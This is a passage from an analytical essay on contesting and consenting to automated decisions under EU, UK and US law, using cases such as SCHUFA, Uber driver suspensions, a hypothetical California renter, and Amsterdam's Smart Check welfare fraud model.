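Companies might avoid Article 22 if one produces a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, because the bank made the choice. But if only the bank had made a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

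The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. A regulator can therefore act even if no driver has objected, much as it can under the AI Act.

Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* connects the Dutch decision with this reasoning. On that view, calling software an aid to human decisions is not enough, and any human review must be able to change the outcome. The SCHUFA ruling could also apply to a fraud alert that staff nearly always confirm, though the meaning of "draws strongly" is open to dispute. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores surely draws strongly on the score, but it is less clear whether a bank does so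 if it refuses 60% of them after reading each file.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), the same court explained what a person should learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Giving her a complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

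The court linked this right to Article 22's safeguards, because people cannot express a useful view or contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. If a company claims that the reasons are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. This is a sensible way to deal with Uber's worry about fraudsters. A driver accused of making detours needs to know which trips Uber means, but not the dozens of rules the software uses to find other kinds of fraud.

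### One driver's appeal

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision without describing what contesting it involves. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classify contestation systems by whether the law sets detailed rules or a loose standard, and by whether it gives people only a procedure or also a substantive right to a certain result. The GDPR's right is a loose standard and mostly procedural. A company can adapt it to loans or taxi rides, but can also interpret it as requiring only an email address, even if nobody reads the messages.

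American credit card disputes follow much more detailed rules. A customer has 60 days to report a billing error, and the card company must acknowledge her letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The company may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

Suppose a ride-hailing platform's software suspects Leïla, a driver in Lyon, of padding fares. On three evenings she took a longer route than the map recommended, adding €14 to the fares. A tunnel was closed for repairs, but the map did not show it. A real contest would need at least six things:

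| What she needs | What it would look like | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | On Monday at 9:00 she gets a text saying that software has suspended her for suspected detours | She finds out when she cannot log in |
| Reasons | The message lists the three trips, her route, the expected route and the extra fares | She can only reply that she did nothing wrong |
| A chance to answer | She talks to a reviewer and sends the city's notice about the tunnel | The reviewer sees only what the software saw |
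| A reviewer with authority | Someone who played no part in the suspension can reinstate her | Someone sympathetic forwards her complaint to the fraud team |
| A deadline | The platform decides by Wednesday at 9:00 or reopens her account | She wins, but after weeks without income |
| A remedy | The platform restores her account, deletes the fraud flag and pays her for the two lost days | The old flag counts against her next time |

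The GDPR provides some of this. It generally gives a company one month to tell someone what it has done about a request, and two more for complex cases. A month is reasonable for a request to see old records but very long for someone who earns nothing until she gets an answer. If Leïla makes €600 a week, she loses about €2,600 during a month-long appeal, even if she wins. The card customer is better protected because she keeps her money while the dispute continues.

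If the dispute were over €14, the platform could let Leïla keep driving until it had heard her. If a passenger accused her of assault, suspending her first would be easier to defend, but the platform should then hear her quickly. When a person should act depends on what could go wrong for passengers and the driver during the wait.

Low ratings are harder to contest than detours, because Leïla can't disprove a passenger's opinion. She might still have a good case. Suppose the platform removes drivers whose last 50 ratings average below 4.6 out of 5, and she has 44 fives and six ones, for an average of 4.52. Two of the low ratings came from passengers angry that she refused to carry more people than her car had seats. Without those two, her average would be 4.67. She can make this argument only if she knows the threshold and which trips received the low ratings, and only if the reviewer has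 the power to exclude a rating.

The reviewer may also decide against her, perhaps because the tunnel was open on one of the three evenings. A fair contest requires the platform to answer her point about the tunnel, but not to reinstate her. A reply that said only "We have reviewed your account and our decision is final" would not show that anyone had considered that point. If the reply is inadequate, she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

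### People who never appeal

Appeals correct mistakes only for the drivers who file them. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision. Suppose software wrongly suspends 1,000 drivers and 400 of them do not know about this right. If one in ten of the others appeals, and 80% of those appeals succeed, the platform corrects 48 of the 1,000 mistakes.

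Drivers who appeal are probably not the worst off. An appeal takes time, some confidence and usually a good command of the language. The drivers in one of the 2023 Uber cases belonged to a union, the ADCU, and had support from Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data. A driver who is behind on his rent may take the first job he finds instead of appealing.

For someone who cares only about reducing errors, 952 uncorrected mistakes would be a strong reason to spend the money on testing the software. Under the procedural justification, it also matters why drivers did not appeal. Drivers suffer an injustice if they never learned about the right or could not afford to wait, but not if they knew they could appeal and chose not to. Low use of an appeal process may therefore be a procedural failure too, but a company cannot tell until it finds out people's reasons for not appealing.

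The third objection is that appeals correct decisions one at a time and leave a bad rule in place. If the map keeps omitting the tunnel, the software will suspend another driver the next evening. Michigan's hearings had the same weakness. After Leïla's successful appeal, a platform could reduce this weakness by correcting the map and reopening every suspension that involved the tunnel, including those of drivers who never complained. Kaminski and Urban want both an individual right to contest and system-wide regulation.

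Collective action answers all three objections better than an individual appeal. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of 171 people, most of whom probably would not have pursued Uber through a foreign regulator on their own. The complaint was about the practice of automated suspension, so nobody had to prove that their own suspension was a mistake. The authority's decision also covers incidents elsewhere in Europe.

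But the decision took six years, and drivers who lost their accounts in 2019 needed an answer that year. The fine also does not compensate anyone. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, told Reuters it is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

A collective claim can also deal with decisions too small to be worth appealing. In a 2026 case on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver is offered the ride. A driver underpaid by 40 cents a ride would be unlikely to appeal over a single ride, but would lose €800 over 2,000 rides. A court would first have to accept that such small decisions affect drivers significantly, perhaps by considering them together.

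Neither kind of challenge can replace the other. Leïla can explain why she drove around a closed tunnel, which WIE International cannot do, but she probably cannot show that an entire pay system is unlawful. The design framework in Kars Alfrink and colleagues' *Contestable AI by Design* (2022) therefore includes both requests for human review and tools that let outside parties examine a system.

### Moving the person from before the decision to after it

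The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions. The European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus. PPC Land describes the proposal as turning an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate. The three regimes compare roughly like this:

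| | Current EU law | The Commission's proposal | UK law under the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Barred unless an exception applies | Allowed if a condition applies | Generally allowed with safeguards |
| Possible grounds | Contract, law or explicit consent | The same three, but a contract decision qualifies even if a human could have made it | Also the company's "legitimate interests" |
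| After the decision | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a right to contest | The same | The same, plus information about the decision |

The UK column leaves out decisions that use sensitive data, which remain more restricted. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a symbolic review like the one in Kraków should not let a company escape the safeguards in Britain either.

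*€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, warns that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK. Uber could perhaps have relied on legitimate interests to let software suspend drivers without asking a human first, but it would still have had to inform drivers properly and let them contest the decision before a person. The Dutch authority found that Uber had not informed drivers adequately, so Uber might have lost on that point alone. Otherwise, the outcome would have depended on the quality of its appeals. Under current EU law, the appeals matter only after Uber has shown that an exception applies.

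The Commission's proposal would have a similar effect for companies that have a contract with the person. Uber could no longer fail the "necessary" test merely because its staff could have made the same decisions. Legislators were still negotiating this proposal in July 2026, when the EU's changes to the AI Act came into force.

There is a reasonable case for both reforms. A human check before every decision costs money and delays people whom the software would have approved at once. If the check is as superficial as the Amsterdam court suspected Uber's was, it protects nobody, and the company might do more good by paying for a few reviewers who consider appeals carefully. Relying on appeals would suit an applicant for a €10 phone contract, who can wait a few days for a decision or try another company.

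It would suit Leïla less well, because she would lose income before anyone heard her case. The safeguards in the table give her a hearing but include no rule on who pays for the days she could not work. If the platform had to pay her for those days whenever she won, it would have a financial reason to check doubtful cases before suspending anyone, even where the law did not require it.

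## California's choice between refusing an automated decision and appealing it

European drivers can contest an automated suspension only after software has imposed it. From 1 January 2027, California will give some people the right to refuse an automated decision before it is made, but a business can often avoid offering that right by promising a human appeal.

The rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which helps enforce the California Consumer Privacy Act. Its board adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have an extra year to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

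### Which decisions the rules cover

The rules apply to "significant decisions", which National Law Review describes as those that provide or deny things like lending, housing or education. Jobs, pay and healthcare also count. The rules cover only for-profit companies that have annual revenue above roughly $25 million, trade in the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data. They don't cover a landlord with a dozen apartments or a state agency like Michigan's. They may also do little for someone whose bank refuses them a loan, because the privacy act largely exempts data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law.

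The rules also cover only technology that replaces human decision-making, or "substantially" replaces it because the business acts on the output without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the definition of human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
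- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

Someone who confirms every score without reading the file fails the second condition. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), notes that the European guidelines on Article 22 likewise rule out "fabricating human involvement". Neither test sets a minimum review time.

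Under these rules, a business that involves a qualified reviewer in every decision does not have to offer applicants notice, an opt-out or an appeal. CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, such as a score that a manager treats as a key factor. The agency dropped that provision in May 2025 after heavy criticism, and it now defends the narrower definition by saying it targets a higher-risk use of the technology.

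Exempting reviewed decisions from the right to refuse is reasonable if the aim is to prevent errors and the reviewers are good. The exemption is harder to defend as a way to protect consent. A person who objects to being scored by a program has the same objection when an employee reads the score, but she loses the right to refuse the scoring.

### One renter, two routes

Suppose Dana, a self-employed carpenter in Sacramento, applies to rent an apartment from a large property company. The company's software scores the bank statements each applicant uploads, then accepts or refuses the applicant without human involvement. Dana's statements show two months with no income. She has a signed contract for all of next year, but the form has nowhere to put it.

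The company must give her a notice by the time it collects the data it plans to feed into the software. The notice must explain what the company uses the software for, which kinds of information affect the output and how the output leads to a decision. It must also tell her how to opt out and how the company would decide if she did. If the company relies on the appeal exception, the notice must instead tell her how to appeal.

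If the company offers an opt-out, Dana can use it as soon as she reads the notice. The method must be easy and take few steps, according to *7221(d)*, a page on the compliance website myctrl.tools. Once she has opted out, the company must not start processing her information with the software. An employee decides instead, and might notice the contract if Dana attaches it.

If the company chooses the appeal route, the software refuses Dana first. She can then send the contract to a reviewer, who must consider it, understand the software's output and have the power to reverse the refusal. This is much the same standard as in the definition of human involvement, but Dana can also give the reviewer her own information.

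| | Opt-out | Human appeal |
|---|---|---|
| When a person acts | Before any decision | After the software refuses her |
| Must the company consider her contract? | The rules set no standard for the human process | Yes, if she submits it |
| Can she have a refusal reconsidered? | Not under these rules | Yes |
| Can she avoid the software's judgment? | Yes, at least without a human involved | No |
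| Main danger | A slow or careless human process | The apartment has gone before she wins |

The last row matters a lot for housing. A company generally has 45 days to respond to an appeal and can extend this to 90, and the rules don't require it to hold the apartment in the meantime. Even if the reviewer agrees with Dana, the apartment may already be gone. A rejected job applicant may face the same problem once someone else has started work.

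Opting out may not keep the program out of the decision. The rules define the technology by the absence of human involvement, so the company could argue that an employee may still look at the program's score for people who opt out. Dana might not mind, as long as the employee also reads her contract. But another applicant who wanted no program to judge her would have gained only a human reviewer. The company's argument may fail, because myctrl.tools' *7221(m)* describes the rule as a ban on processing an applicant's information with "that ADMT" (the agency's abbreviation for the technology), which could mean the program itself.

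Job applicants may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. National Law Review describes a separate exception for admission and hiring, which a business can use if the software only assesses how well someone would perform at work or in an educational programme, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. So the job seekers who clearly valued an opt-out in the hiring experiment could lose it because the software works well. The apparent right to refuse therefore depends on a harm-reduction condition. For Dana's apartment, by contrast, the company must offer an opt-out or an appeal however accurate its software is.

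### Whether an appeal can stand in for consent

Many applicants would do better with an appeal than by opting out. Suppose 1,000 renters can all afford the apartments they apply for. The software wrongly refuses 100 of them, while the company's employees, working alone, would wrongly refuse 120. If 50 of the 100 appeal and reviewers reverse 40 of those refusals, 60 mistakes remain, half as many as if everyone had opted out. But if the apartments are gone by the time the reviewers reply, the appeals achieve almost nothing, leaving about 100 wrongful refusals with the software compared with 120 by employees.

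An appeal also gives Dana two chances to be accepted, first by the software and then by a person. If she wants the apartment and a fair hearing, and the appeal is quick, she has little reason to prefer the opt-out.

She has a good reason to want to refuse the automated decision, rather than appeal it later, if she objects to the company using the software on her at all. By the time she can appeal, the software has already judged her, and winning would only reverse its judgment. Offering her an appeal is a bit like telling a patient who refused an operation that a second surgeon will check the first one's work, when the patient wasn't complaining about its quality.

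California also, oddly, lets the company choose whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. If people are owed a say over automated decisions, the company should not be able to replace it with an appeal, and if they are owed a hearing, those who opt out should get one too. The state could have required companies to offer an opt-out beforehand and an appeal to anyone who did not use it. Offering both would cost more, but the company would already need employees who could decide an application properly.

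A defender could reply that the rules protect people from bad decisions, and that either an opt-out or an appeal does this well enough. This is the most natural reading of the exception, and it means that the opt-out is only partly a consent rule, even though it looks like one.

### Informed and voluntary

Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that individual consent could justify most automated decisions, even if every business had to ask for it. They start from the argument that when someone agrees to let laws restrict her freedom because this serves her interests, the state's power over her becomes an extension of her own choice. The same could be true of the power a company's software has over her, but only if her agreement is informed and voluntary.

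Opacity undermines the first condition in two ways. People often do not know that a business is using a system on them, or the business keeps secret how the system works. Even a business that hides nothing may use a model too complex for most people to understand. Stone and Mittelstadt add that a person might also need to know about the training data and how the business uses the software in its wider process, because both affect her likely result. They think better disclosure could solve the problem of secrecy, but that some of the public will never understand the technology well enough.

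The second condition requires reasonable alternatives. A defendant has none when the only court available uses a risk score, and a renter has hardly any if the one landlord without screening software is 60 miles from her job. Going without is a reasonable alternative only when the thing offered matters little, so Stone and Mittelstadt would keep individual consent for low-stakes decisions.

The argument about alternatives is strong against a take-it-or-leave-it form but much weaker against a good opt-out, because it assumes that refusing the software means giving up the apartment, or at least looking elsewhere. If Dana can refuse the software and still have the same company consider her for the same apartment, just as quickly and on equally fair terms, she has a reasonable alternative however badly she needs somewhere to live. High stakes don't rule out consent, but they do make the quality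 of the human process more important.

The requirement to be informed may also be less demanding than they suggest. Patients consent to anaesthetics without understanding how the drugs work. They need to know roughly what will happen, what could go wrong and what the other options are like. By this standard, California's notice covers the first point fairly well and the other two poorly. It must describe the human alternative, but the company need not reveal how often the software makes mistakes, or whether people who opt out wait longer and succeed less often. Dana would find those figures far more useful than a description of the software's design.

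Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer to a true consent rule. Its exception for explicit consent requires a clear statement from the person, who must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment. A landlord in Lyon who rejected everyone who refused therefore could not rely on the consent of the others. European regulators also doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because employees depend on their employer. In practice, explicit consent therefore needs a real alternative, as Stone and Mittelstadt's argument implies.

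A European applicant who agrees to an automated decision also keeps her right to contest it. California treats refusal and appeal as substitutes, whereas Article 22 treats agreement as a reason to permit automation and still requires appeal as a safeguard. The European approach seems better, because an applicant can agree to let a program judge her without agreeing to accept its mistakes.

### Who pays for saying no

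An opt-out does little for people if using it puts them at a disadvantage. California forbids businesses to retaliate against people who use their rights, so the property company could not charge Dana a fee or reject her for opting out. But many of the disadvantages of opting out would not look like retaliation.

Delay is the most likely drawback of opting out. If the software takes two minutes and the one employee who handles opt-outs takes five days, Dana will lose any apartment that the company lets in the meantime. This can happen without anyone intending it. The company may have hired only one employee because few people opt out, and few people may opt out because they know the wait is long.

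Opting out can also arouse suspicion. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants will fall behind on their rent. If 20% of them opt out, perhaps because they expect a low score, and 5% of the other 800 do, then 40 people from each group opt out. Half of those who opt out will fall behind, compared with a fifth of all applicants. A manager who notices this has a reason to be wary of everyone who opts out, although 40 of the 80 would pay on time. If half of those 40 hear about the manager's attitude and stop opting out, the share who will fall behind rises to two-thirds, which gives the manager more reason for suspicion. A ban on retaliation should stop the manager from counting the opt-out against Dana, but if he did so anyway, she would struggle to prove it.

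A person who opts out of a mediocre automated decision may get a worse one from a human. A company that has moved nearly all its work to software has little reason to keep its best employees reading applications, and those who remain may be biased or out of practice.

Refusing an automated decision is hardest for people who cannot wait. A renter with savings can spend another week in a hotel, but one whose lease ends on Friday will probably accept the automated decision. More generally, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that socially and economically marginalised people have the fewest reasonable alternatives, so if automated power needs consent to be legitimate, they will more often live under illegitimate power. A well-designed opt-out would reduce but not remove this inequality. The company could help by holding an apartment until it has decided, or by having the same employees handle opt-outs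 and a random sample of ordinary applications, so that nobody could tell from the queue who had refused.

The number of people who opt out is a poor measure of whether the right works. If 2% opt out, the others may like the software or may not have seen the notice. An inspector would learn more by submitting matched pairs of applications, one with an opt-out and one without, and comparing the waiting times and results.

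### Does silence count as agreement?

In California, a company does not need Dana's consent to run the software. myctrl.tools' *7221(n)* covers someone who did not opt out in response to the notice and objects only after processing has begun. The company must then honour her request, but it was allowed to start because she had not opted out. In Europe, silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, let alone explicit consent.

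Silence can be real agreement. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving it to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, everyone present has accepted Tuesday. The philosopher A. John Simmons used a case like this to work out when silence counts as agreement. People must know that someone is asking for their agreement and how long they have to object. Objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have very harmful consequences for them.

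California's rules formally meet some of these conditions by requiring a prominent notice and an easy way to opt out. But Dana may scroll past the notice while uploading bank statements, and then her silence is no evidence of what she wants. The time limit is also unclear. She can object after processing starts, but software that decides in two minutes may have refused her before she finishes reading. And if opting out means losing the apartment, her silence is weak evidence of agreement even if she read the whole notice.

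Requiring an explicit yes would only address applicants' inattention. Most people would probably click "I agree" as quickly as they accept cookies, and if someone agrees because she fears the slow queue, her click is no more voluntary than her silence would have been. Asking applicants to choose between two clearly described routes, with neither selected in advance, would give better evidence of what they want, as long as the human route was a good one.

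### Three laws that do not rest on individual consent

Other American laws put the person at different points, and none of the three below gives the individual a right to refuse the software.

| Law | When a person must act | Can the individual refuse the software? | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Never | She can ask, but the employer can say no | The city has enforced it since July 2023 |
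| Colorado's SB 26-189 | After a bad outcome, if she asks and review is commercially reasonable | No | Signed 14 May 2026, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Before a dismissal or disciplinary decision that rests primarily on software | No | Signed 30 September 2026, operative from 1 July 2027 |

New York City's law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women's selection rate is 0.75 times men's. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

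Employers must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and the notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process. Under the city's rules, however, employers do not have to provide one. The notice gives candidates time to apply elsewhere, which may help those with several options. It does not make a candidate's decision to continue voluntary in Stone and Mittelstadt's sense, because the only sure way to refuse the software is to give up on the job.

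Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's 2024 AI law with a narrower one. Unlike California's privacy rules, it also applies when a human makes the final decision. It covers software whose output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects its outcome. A business must give notice beforehand, but a prominent public notice or link is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain what the software did. The person can then correct factual errors in their data and ask for human review, but has no right to correct a score or a prediction.

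The reviewer must have training, enough information to understand the output and the authority to override the decision, and must consider the available primary evidence. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output", so resisting automation bias is part of the legal definition. This requirement is sensible, but a single decision can hardly show that a reviewer met it, because a careful reviewer and a deferential one will both uphold a correct refusal.

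The larger doubt is that companies could use the words "to the extent commercially reasonable" to avoid reviewing decisions. Suppose a company refuses 10,000 people, 6,000 of them ask for review, and each review takes 20 minutes. That is 2,000 hours, or about one employee's working year. A large insurer could easily afford this, but a small firm might claim it could not. The excuse becomes stronger as a program refuses more people, even though mass refusals may be a sign that something has gone wrong. The attorney general must adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027 and could limit the excuse. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals cannot sue. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the law's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower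 Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

**SB 947**, California's new employment law, requires a human check whether or not the employee asks for one. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on software, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, presented it as protection from harm, and his office quotes him warning that workers have no safeguards against "robo bosses".

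How much the law protects people will depend on what counts as corroboration. The person reviewing an output can use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files or witness interviews, but can also use the data that produced it. Suppose software recommends dismissing a delivery driver for 14 late deliveries. A manager checks the delivery log the software used, counts the same 14 and approves the dismissal. The log does not show that the van kept breaking down, and the law doesn't require the manager to ask the driver. Michigan's staff made a similar mistake when they checked fraud findings by applying the same rules as the software.

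The driver must receive a written notice with the decision, naming a person to contact, and can request a description of the data about him. SB 947 does not give him the right to make that person reconsider. In a lawsuit, once someone shows that the employer used software for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a court can also award damages.

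SB 947 could weaken the driver's position under the privacy rules, which continue to apply to large employers. If the manager who corroborates the dismissal also meets the three-part definition of human involvement, the decision no longer counts as automated, and the employer does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. The driver would then be less likely to be dismissed by mistake, but he would lose his right to appeal under those rules.

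SB 947 doesn't let individual employees waive the human check, which makes sense because employers could otherwise put a waiver in every contract. A union can waive it in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement says so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. A union can bargain over how an employer uses the software, whereas Dana can only accept the software or risk joining the queue.

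## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and consent by the people affected as a group

A representative can consent on behalf of a group, as when a union agrees to an employer's software for its members. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council might have played a similar role for people on welfare. The city consulted it about Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and the Participation Council told the city to stop. The city went ahead anyway, tried the model on real applicants and then abandoned it because it performed badly.

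### Choosing whom to investigate

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and she may wait longer for her money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the Pulitzer Center republished from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

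The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of those it investigated. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The team had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm in the national childcare benefit system had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam chose a model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

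Smart Check also included human review. *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry for the system, describes one employee who checks whether a flagged application deserves investigation, another who investigates it, and a third who makes the decision. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias. As described, this was more human involvement than Uber's drivers had, but it did not satisfy the Participation Council.

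### Whose wrongful investigations count

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
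| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, they were 70% more likely. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because it also counts applicants who did warrant investigation, who cannot be wrongly flagged. The last row shows the opposite pattern, with flags more often mistaken when the applicant was Dutch.

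In a test on recent applications, which had no consequences for the applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team corrected this by giving more weight in the training data to past cases in which a Western applicant had deserved investigation or a non-Western applicant had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. After that, almost equal shares of the two groups were wrongly flagged.

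But the team corrected only for nationality. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken. The city also tested the caseworkers' decisions and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city's data scientists could calculate every row of the table, but their training gave them no special authority to decide which row mattered most.

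### What the Participation Council objected to

The Participation Council had 15 members, including welfare recipients and advocates. City staff first presented the plan to them in autumn 2021 and met with them twice more. After hearing the members, the team removed some variables, including age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued".

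Some of the opposition came from worries about errors, which a model that made no mistakes would remove. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the group, said it had not wanted a pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate. Henk Kroon, who helps recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that mistakes would be harder to correct once officials could hide behind "digital walls".

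The letter also called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. For every 1,000 applicants, the city would score about 970 honest people to find about 30 dishonest ones. But caseworkers already read every application, so the algorithm would not change the number of honest people screened. The objection is incomplete without a reason why a score is worse than a caseworker's reading.

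Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, doubted that a government has the right to use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. A caseworker who notices a missing bank statement has found a problem with that application, but when a model raises someone's score because she has claimed benefits before, she is treated as a suspect because she resembles other people. She could object to that even if the model were usually right, much as Loomis objected to a sentence based on group data.

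Recipients and their advocates also disliked the model's purpose. They complained about low benefits, constant paperwork and distrust from officials, and a better way of finding suspicious applications would fix none of these. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected city council, complained most clearly about having no say. She and her colleagues heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had set for the pilot to begin. She thought the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote. The people who spoke for recipients could only object, and the politicians with the power to decide did not get the chance to use it.

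### The live pilot

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the city's register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others to be.

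The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Its flagging threshold of 0.56 was therefore too low for ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it. The new bias is harder to explain.

Some of the gap may have been due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, it would have wrongly flagged women about 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in seven. With more wrongful flags, chance would be much less likely to produce the same percentage gap. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing.

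It is also unclear what the city could compare the model with. The joint investigation describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the second account is right, nobody knows whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants better.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult for him to justify a heavily biased algorithm. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. Applications went back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected.

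Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check, as the Participation Council had asked 20 months earlier. It stopped because the model performed poorly in the pilot, not because welfare recipients had refused it. If the pilot had gone well, the city might still be using Smart Check.

### Why good reasons would not have been enough

If the model had worked, the city could have offered reasons that few people would dispute. Honest applicants do not want investigators in their homes, and people who receive money by mistake can end up in debt. Shared reasons like these are important in John Rawls's theory of public reason. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, so the constitution's defenders must appeal to widely accepted beliefs rather than a religious or moral doctrine that other reasonable people may not share. Reuben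 Binns has suggested that public reasons could also limit the power of people who make decisions with algorithms.

Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that this can make automated systems legitimate. Rawls mainly applied public reason to constitutional essentials, such as basic liberties, because he wanted it to be complete, meaning that shared reasons alone should settle most of the questions people use it to answer. Shared reasons can support a right to vote, but they are much less likely to determine how much bias is acceptable in a fraud model or how often to audit it.

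In Amsterdam's choice of a fairness measure, for example, everyone involved could accept that the city must treat groups equally and still disagree about which row of the table shows equal treatment. One person may reasonably care most about the burden on each group, and another about whether a flag means the same thing for everyone.

Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. A group with very similar beliefs, perhaps a profession, may share enough reasons to settle detailed questions. The philosopher Iason Gabriel also argues that some systems have become part of society's basic structure, where public reason does apply. Welfare is arguably part of that structure. If so, public reason could rule out a model that counted foreign nationality against applicants, but the city would still have several permissible models and no agreed way to choose between them.

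### Equal influence instead of agreement

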